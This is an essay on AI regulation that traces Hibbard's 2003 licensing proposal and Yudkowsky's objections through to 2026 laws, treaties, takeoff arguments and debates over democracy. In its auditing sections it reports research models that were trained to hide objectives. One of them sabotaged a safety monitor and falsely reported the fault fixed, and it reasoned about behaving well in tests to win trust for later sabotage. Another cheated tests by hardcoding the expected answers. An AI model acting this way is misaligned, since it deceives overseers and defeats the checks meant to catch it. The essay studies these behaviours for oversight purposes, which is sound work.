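A modern language model is a neural network. The code people write for it describes how to do the arithmetic and how to adjust the network's internal numbers, or *weights*, during training. The weights hold what the model has learned. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. An inspector who read one every second without stopping would need about 2,200 years, and would not find one that meant "values profit", because what a network has learned is usually spread over many weights.

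An inspector could still examine the reward. Under Hibbard's draft, officials would have reviewed the program that recognised happiness, the labelled faces and voices it learned from, and the machine's training records, all of which are files that somebody wrote or collected. Yudkowsky's objection overlooks this advantage of regulating the reward. But it helps only if the reward is a good guide to what the machine will do.

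Models can acquire habits without being rewarded for them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of an invented assistant called PRISM-4. In one set of documents, the assistant quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers never showed the model a conversation in which an assistant did this, but it also favoured Russia's interests when they told it in its instructions that it was PRISM-4.

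An inspector who checked only the rewards would have found nothing wrong with this model. Hibbard could reply that a preference for Russia is a value, wherever it came from, and so breaks his rule. That seems right, but then inspectors would also have to study the finished machine.

### What happens when people audit a finished model

Researchers test this kind of inspection with *auditing games*, in which one group gives a model a secret fault and another group tries to find it. For a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores in ways people did not want, then trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams discovered the hidden objective.

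That is better than Yudkowsky's objection would suggest, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The same people cannot repeat the game, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore gave the task to AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the same game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had also used this game to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate how well the agents would do on a new one.

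Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internal activity and a way to search its training data were key to winning. A government inspector with only a chat window would be at a serious disadvantage, so a law like Hibbard's would have to give officials the weights and the data as well.

AuditBench is a larger and more varied test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 faults, two ways of teaching the fault, and two methods of training the model not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten final guesses at its fault, succeeding if any of them was right. The table gives some of the results across all the models.

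| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus reports from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

The honesty tool made matters worse because models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. A regulator misled in this way would also waste time, and it could unjustly revoke an honest developer's licence.

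The investigator also failed to use some good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool for examining its internal activity pointed to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever it discussed a specific law. The investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs through ordinary conversation. The same kind of internal tool raised this to 8, and two of the text-based helpers raised it to 15.

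The method of training mattered as much as the tools. The investigator succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their fault from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% with models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a future superintelligence would resemble more. The researchers warned that their planted faults might be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves, because brief extra training changes only a small part of a model.

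*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives a reason for some of these differences. It also studied models with a planted bias. An auditor who could only talk to a model found the bias more often when the model stated it more readily, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). Audits by conversation therefore depend heavily on how readily the model discloses its bias, and an inspector should worry most about a machine that has learned not to disclose what it values.

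### Catching a saboteur that does not hide

Anthropic also audits its own models before release. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a test of whether these audits would catch a model that was working against the company. They prepared five models, of which three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An auditing program produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

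He got all five right. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. One saboteur revealed itself when the program instructed it to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor checked for, left the fault unfixed, and reported that the service was working again.

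The auditing program alone exposed only one of the three. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging thousands of scores hid the evidence among many cases of merely odd behaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This supports Hibbard's confidence in expert staff more than his hope that machines would check other machines.

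But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. In one conversation, an employee demanded an unauthorised release, and the model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. It then considered whether the situation was real or a test, and wrote that obeying the security rules in a test might win it trust that it could use for sabotage later. It refused the employee. Someone who saw only the refusal would have thought the model was well behaved, but the auditors caught it because they could read its reasoning.

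### What a clean inspection is worth

All these auditors were looking for one planted fault. Hibbard's inspectors would have had a harder task. His rule allowed a machine only one initial value, human happiness, so they would have had to show that it had no others, and an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of that.

Suppose that one design in ten has a hidden goal, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they find 58% of hidden goals, the best rate in the AuditBench table, the chance that a design which passes still has one is

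(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If they find only 22%, as with the hardest models, the inspection reduces the risk from 10% to about 8%, which would still be too high to license a reactor.

Hibbard put the burden of proof on the designers. Inspectors who applied this strictly would have to refuse every powerful design at present, since no developer can prove what its model values. The rule would then work as a ban until the science improved, and Hibbard had rejected a ban as unworkable. More lenient inspectors would approve machines on evidence like that in the example.

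Hibbard's other safeguard is to have safe machines check later ones. This is already partly in use, though with no guarantee that the first machines are safe. Anthropic has existing Claude models write research code for the next generation, generate some of its training data and help assess it. Treutlein and colleagues ran their experiment because a disloyal model in that role could undermine the safety work on its successors. A reader of Anthropic's 2025 post raised a similar worry and suggested having models with planted faults audit copies of themselves to see whether they would report the faults they found.

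### Finding the machines

Inspectors must also know where the machines are. Hibbard relied on *N*, his threshold of 10¹⁵ operations per second, to pick out the few machines that mattered. A single chip can now reach it. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, and its successor, the B200, performs about twice as many. In the more precise 64-bit arithmetic used for supercomputer rankings, the H100 reaches less than a tenth of *N*. The draft does not specify which kind of arithmetic counts, so lawyers could also dispute whether a machine meets the threshold.

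On the 16-bit reading, a university department that trained a model on one such chip would need a licence or an exemption. Hibbard's limits for single chips became outdated even faster. He thought the chip technology of the time would stop improving at about 10¹² operations per second, but Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console from 2020, performs about 10¹³. His outlaw in Kazakhstan needed a million consoles to reach *N*, and would need about a hundred today.

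Present laws mostly count the total number of operations used to train a model instead of the speed of a machine. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at *N* would take

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 317 years, to do that much. A company that wants to finish in 100 days needs more than a thousand times the speed. A total also closes a gap in Hibbard's draft, because an owner can't escape it by running a slower machine for longer. However, it doesn't measure how much computing a model uses after training, when it is at work.

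To enforce a threshold set in operations, inspectors need a way to count them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. A developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and they would check it against the snapshots. Others have suggested chips that stop working unless they receive a fresh licence. This is very close to Hibbard's inspection certificate, although the resemblance is no evidence that anyone took the idea from him. Inspectors could use such chips to find out how much training a developer had done, but not what the model valued.

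Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey cites two other writers who considered controls on hardware. Gwern Branwen argued, as Hibbard had, that a small number of expensive chip factories would be easy to regulate and impossible to build in secret. Anthony Berglas had wanted to outlaw more powerful processors, but he told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed such restrictions could work.

### The treaty that MIRI's governance team drafted

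In 2025 the technical governance team at MIRI published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and monitored smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept where inspectors could monitor it. That threshold is about 16 times *N*, surprisingly close to Hibbard's guess.

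The next table compares the draft's limits with those in current laws. California's limit is in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

| Rule | Operations in training | Time needed at *N* |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring begins | 10²² | about 4 months |
| MIRI draft, ban begins | 10²⁴ | about 32 years |
| EU AI Act, extra duties begin | 10²⁵ | about 317 years |
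| California, extra duties begin | 10²⁶ | about 3,170 years |

Like Hibbard's strict scheme, the draft treaty includes control of chips, international inspection and legal limits on who may do the work. But Hibbard wanted a government project to build a superintelligence under supervision, while the treaty would ban anyone from building one and would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer.

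This difference makes the inspectors' work much easier, because under the treaty they would count chips and operations without judging anyone's values. Yudkowsky's 2003 objection therefore does not apply. Hidden chips would still be hard to find, and research would be hard to police because it needs no large building. The limits would also have to fall as better methods let developers do more with less computing. The team acknowledged that such advances could weaken the treaty, and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

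### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

The European Union, California and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage risks or submit to audits. In the EU, a company whose model carries systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the state about critical incidents.

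These laws govern procedures, so an official doesn't need to know a model's goals to check whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported an accident in time. Yudkowsky predicted that a law on Friendly AI would produce code that only looked compliant. Compliance with these laws could be just as superficial if a company ran every test but learned little from the results. But the laws do produce records that outsiders can examine, and the inspectors Hibbard proposed would need those records too.

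Some developers have promised to do more than the law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The looser version of Hibbard's scheme also placed inspectors inside the design teams, but they could refuse a licence, whereas evaluators working under a voluntary pledge have only the powers the company gives them.

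### Governments that do regulate values

Two governments have made rules about the values that an AI system expresses. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical document explains how to test for this. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

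China has thus made a rule about values enforceable by applying it to outputs. Officials can check a model's answers without knowing whether it believes in socialism. That may be enough for censorship, but Hibbard was worried about how a machine would behave once it was powerful, and a machine can give good answers for bad reasons. Testing outputs may also miss faults like one in AuditBench, where a model gave nothing but praise to people who presented themselves as Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A thousand questions from ordinary users would not have revealed the fault.

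The American rule is narrower because it affects only companies that sell to the federal government. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The order lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing a model's instructions and test results, and tells agencies to avoid demanding its weights where practicable. It therefore governs outputs, with some disclosure of procedures.

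One clause does concern motives, but those of the developers, who must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. An official enforcing this would have to show what the developers intended, and could look for evidence in their e-mails, written instructions and staff testimony. Courts have long used such evidence to establish people's intentions, but they have no experience of establishing a machine's.

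## Would there be time to regulate, and who should decide?

Even a rule that inspectors could enforce would be useless if superintelligence arrived first. On 23 May 2003 Ben Goertzel told the SL4 list that timing was the key point dividing the two camps. One camp, he wrote, thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, because someone might have a radical insight into AI design and build a system that then improved itself. The other expected people to approach true AI gradually, which would give government regulation and careful peer review a chance to work. Hibbard quoted Goertzel's message in full in his reply three days later.

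Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring the safeguards that a soft takeoff would allow, while much of what the Singularity Institute said applied more to a hard one. If so, the two sides were partly giving advice for different situations, one with time to prevent harm and one with little or none. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which did not reassure him much.

His diagnosis explains only part of the disagreement. A machine that mistakes mannequins for happy people has the wrong goal even if it develops slowly, and a slow takeoff would not make a selfish owner less selfish. But it would give people time to notice and address either problem. Yudkowsky had already said on 10 May that programs unable to improve themselves rapidly were not the kind of AI he worried about.

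Illustration 9: the speed of self-improvement. Suppose that a machine takes 2 years to double its ability, and that each later doubling takes a fixed fraction *f* of the time of the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

2 + 2*f* + 2*f*² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − *f*).

| *f* | First doubling | Second | Third | All the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 4 years |
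| 0.9 | 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | No limit |

Physical limits would stop a real machine from doubling its ability infinitely many times. But the three cases look identical for the first two years. A government that spends those years deciding whether to take the machine seriously will have 18 years left if *f* is 0.9, and only 2 if it is 0.5.

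### Why Hibbard expected a slow approach

Hibbard agreed that intelligence would eventually increase very quickly, but only after a long, gradual approach. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the singularity might come years or decades after them. He cited the design theorist Donald Norman's view that people overestimate technology's short-term progress and underestimate its long-term effects. In 2001 Hibbard had already called Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines in about 30 years too optimistic.

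One of his reasons was the *grounding problem*, which is how to connect words with experience. He argued that nobody can reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He thought that no current research was making real progress on this and that solving it would take much faster computers.

Hibbard was right about the computers, but the need for grounding has delayed machines less than he expected. Language models trained only on text can explain how to calm a frightened horse, without any direct experience of horses. For a forecast of when machines will become powerful, what they can do matters more than how they learned to do it, though Hibbard could say that such models do not really understand horses.

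His second reason was that wisdom takes time, because applying intelligence well requires many fine judgements about values, which people take decades to learn. He pointed out that higher animals generally mature more slowly than lower ones, and thought a superintelligence might need more experience than a person. In 2005 he added that it could acquire an accurate model of the human world only through extensive contact with people, which would be slow and hard to conceal.

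A machine can have many conversations at once, though. If it needed 30 years of conversation to understand people, a million copies talking at the same time would accumulate that much in about 16 minutes. But extra copies don't help when the machine has to wait for an outcome, such as whether a couple who married today will still be happy in ten years. Hibbard's argument is therefore stronger for a machine that has to learn what satisfies people in the long run than for one that only has to learn how to persuade them, and a machine that has only learned to persuade might be powerful enough to be dangerous.

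He also expected unforeseen technical problems. These often delay complicated technologies, but that gives no idea how long the delay will last.

Finally, Hibbard doubted that anyone could keep the first intelligent machines secret for long. He expected them to be built in a wealthy, open society like the United States, which has plenty of whistle-blowers. He also thought that a machine that valued human happiness, or one with the Institute's goal of friendliness, would bring about the singularity openly. But the law is needed for unsafe machines, which might have good reason to hide.

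### Waiting for a breakthrough

In 2003, Hibbard wanted regulation to wait until a project made a breakthrough. Waiting helps lawmakers avoid regulating the wrong thing, such as the individual chips that now reach his threshold.

Hibbard's plan works only if there is enough time between the breakthrough and superintelligence to pass a law and hire inspectors. He accepted this, writing that if the singularity came too quickly for the public to react, there was no need to worry about regulation, "because it will be too late."

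By July 2005 he was calling the length of this interval a critical question, which he credited Goertzel with raising. He feared that the people who controlled the machines might control the world before an informed public could agree on a policy. He therefore wanted campaigners to start building a movement urgently, even though the law could wait. The public would then already understand the subject when the breakthrough came, which would save some time.

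Hibbard expected machines to start surprising people with their intelligence, but this would not help officials recognise the breakthrough. Machines have surprised people many times, and each time some experts have said that the machine was not really intelligent. If a law took effect only once experts agreed that a machine was intelligent, that could be after the singularity.

### Entitled to decide, or likely to decide well?

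If there is time for a law, someone has to decide what it requires. Hibbard ended the message containing his draft rule with a section on "the consent of the governed". He argued that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe singularity for it should also respect people enough to involve them in the decision.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that there was "no divine right of democracy". In his view, elections do not make anyone infallible, though they give people the illusion of it. He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that politicians armed with the voters' indignation would be too proud to survive a singularity. He also thought Hibbard's rule showed how democracy would get everyone killed.

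Samantha Atkins had been blunter about the voters eight days earlier. She called Hibbard's faith in them touching and wrote that most Americans believed in demons, read less than one non-fiction book after leaving school, and barely understood simple algebra.

Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. In a note at the end of his first critique, he wrote that this contempt reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery when they gain power.

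This was a fair warning about a group that hoped to build the most powerful machine in history. But it does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that Congress would choose a fatal design, because someone who despises the public may still be right about which designs would kill them.

Both sides confused the claim that voters are entitled to decide with the claim that they would decide well. These are separate claims, just as a patient is entitled to refuse an operation even if his surgeon knows better. Atkins's list of things voters do not know is evidence that they might choose badly, but it would undermine their right to choose only if the right to vote depended on knowledge. Yudkowsky's remark about infallibility does not undermine that right either, since Hibbard never said that voters were infallible.

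But a patient who refuses an operation mainly risks his own life, whereas a majority that approved a fatal machine would also kill everyone who voted against it. A right to vote does not obviously include a right to do that. The objection applies more strongly to a small institute, because even fewer people would have agreed to the risk.

Hibbard also believed that voters would decide fairly well. In 2005 he admitted that democracies do not always work perfectly, but argued that they handle war, famine, disease and poverty better than authoritarian governments do. He was right to compare forms of government, since somebody has to decide. However, countries have faced all four problems many times, and voters can throw out a government that handles one badly. Voters could not learn from a mistake about superintelligence if it killed them.

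Some of Hibbard's own forecasts also weaken his case. He expected the politics of intelligent machines to be "complex and chaotic", and the dangers to compete for attention with attractions such as wealth without work and perfect virtual entertainment. In December 2005 he warned the Institute that if it entered politics to stop others from building AI, it would probably lose, because voters would want the benefits. If Yudkowsky was right about the danger, Hibbard was predicting that voters would make the wrong choice.

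Six years later, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard gave a reason for the public to decide early. He imagined a future in which people's intelligence depends on how large a brain they can afford. Intelligent people would earn more, buy larger brains and become more intelligent still. Eventually they would speak languages that nobody else could learn, and most people would have no part in society's decisions. Voters might still have the right to decide but be unable to follow the debate.

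### Hibbard and Muehlhauser in 2012

Hibbard discussed the same questions in a dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser between April and July 2012. They agreed that artificial general intelligence was likely within the century and might destroy humanity. Muehlhauser was unsure whether the technical or the political problem was harder, and Hibbard thought it was the political one. He compared it to achieving economic stability. People largely know how to do this, he said, by limiting debt and enforcing honest accounting, but politics makes it hard to impose the limits.

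Hibbard worried more about a machine that knew the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" perfectly well and dominated everyone else for their benefit than about one that exterminated people because it could not learn human values. A reader of the dialogue called the first kind a "1% machine" because it would serve the most powerful 1% of humanity. The reader thought such a machine much more likely than an accident that destroyed civilization, but pointed out that some people would call it an acceptable outcome because humanity would survive.

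Muehlhauser doubted that educating the public would be enough, because he thought history suggested that the masses could not make wise decisions about such complex information. He added that experts might think just as poorly. Hibbard agreed that this was frustrating, but pointed to the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements. He hoped a movement about AI could grow out of existing worries over privacy and lost jobs. If Muehlhauser was right about the experts, the voters' ignorance is a poor reason to let experts decide instead.

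Hibbard and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether AI could be slowed down. Hibbard thought this was impossible because too many people wanted what AI could do. Businesses wanted to replace workers, investors to gain an advantage in the market, armies to understand the battlefield, and doctors to cure diseases. He preferred to put the effort into making AI safe and fairly shared, and he wanted a law about what machines value. Muehlhauser thought slowing AI down would be very difficult but possible.

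Hibbard argued, as he did in his later book, that a machine that combined people's values would avoid human extinction because every reasonable person opposes it. Muehlhauser replied that some people think extinction would be better than continued suffering, and that the machine would first need to know what counts as human. He asked, for example, whether a mind copied into a computer would count. He compared building a machine that pursued human values, instead of merely knowing them, to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

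Hibbard considered group hatred the hardest problem. Some people want to subjugate or exterminate others, and a machine that learned everyone's values would learn those wishes too. He suggested "semantic surgery", which would remove such wishes from the machine's model of human values without changing the people who held them.

Someone would have to decide which wishes to remove. A majority that hated a minority would be unlikely to vote to remove its own hatred, so democratic control could produce an unfair machine. Democracies often protect minorities with rights that an ordinary vote cannot take away. Hibbard's machine would need similar protections, and its designers would have to decide on them before the machine began to act.

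### How Yudkowsky came to call for a halt

Muehlhauser told Hibbard that Yudkowsky had once wanted to bring about the singularity as quickly as possible but later reversed his position completely. In 2001 Yudkowsky still thought that a ban would only help those who ignored it, but in March 2023 he asked governments to impose one everywhere.

*Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in *TIME* magazine, responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wrote that more than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman intelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years. He added that researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

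Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit as training methods improved. He thought the governments in the agreement should be willing to destroy a cluster built by a country outside it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

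In the same article, Yudkowsky was much kinder about ordinary people than he had been about Congress. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they said that maybe nobody should build such machines. He called this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. The two views are compatible because rejecting a dangerous machine takes less knowledge than designing a safe one.

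One reader sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing down because experts took the possibility seriously. The second supported safeguards but found the article overwrought. We can learn little about voters from four friends of one reader, but the first friend's answer suggests that the public's decisions may depend heavily on which experts it hears.

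Another reader, who put the risk of disaster below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" because bombing a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. A third thought that people whose estimates differ greatly from other experts' should be cautious about taking extreme actions. But this reader was less troubled by Yudkowsky's article, because it only recommended action to governments, which would also hear from experts with more typical views. That is a good argument for Hibbard's side of the quarrel over democracy, since officials can consult many researchers, even if they may understand the subject less well than the best one.

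Yudkowsky repeated his call in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI. According to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the book argues for a strong international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which opens with an admission that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Hibbard made much the same admission in 2003, when Yudkowsky challenged him to write a regulation.

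In May 2006 Hibbard had asked who except a government could enforce the Institute's design. Yudkowsky now agreed that enforcement must fall to governments, but he wanted them to enforce a prohibition. He still rejected Hibbard's proposals for a government project to build a superintelligence and for inspectors to approve safe designs. He told the *New York Times* that any result except an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death." The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that he considers everything short of prohibition meaningless, including tests of models and research into how they work inside.

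This goes too far even on his own assumptions. If he is right that people need decades to make superintelligence safe, they will have to spend those decades studying how such systems work. Tests that reveal alarming behaviour could also help persuade governments to sign the treaty.

### The evidence by late 2026

Hibbard was right that the public would see powerful AI coming. Large companies have developed it over several years and sold much of it to the public, and more than three years have passed since Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Hibbard also predicted that governments would react if they had time, and some have passed laws. But he expected them to control AI as strictly as nuclear power, where nobody may run a reactor without a licence. The laws passed so far mostly govern developers' procedures.

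These years are evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would appear without warning from one small group's insight, but they are much weaker evidence against a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky feared what would happen once a machine could rapidly improve itself, and a long period of ordinary progress could come before that. In Illustration 9, the first two years are the same whether the rest takes 2 years or 18.

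Better evidence would come from how much AI already speeds up AI research. The process has begun, since Anthropic has its Claude models write research code for their successors. People disagree about how much time this saves, partly because it is easy to count the code that a model writes and hard to tell how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes

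0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.68

of its former time, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for the computers to finish and work out what the results mean.

A small speedup in research today would not rule out a large one later. If AI did half of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so research could speed up modestly for years and then suddenly. The sudden speedup might never come if the last tasks included experiments that AI could not make faster.

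Even a record of how quickly new models arrive would be hard to interpret. If a company produces its next model in half the time, the previous model may have helped, or the company may have bought twice as many chips. To separate the two, officials would need to know how the company used its staff, computers and AI systems, including unreleased ones. Whistle-blowers might reveal some of this, as Hibbard hoped, but a law could require companies to report it regularly.
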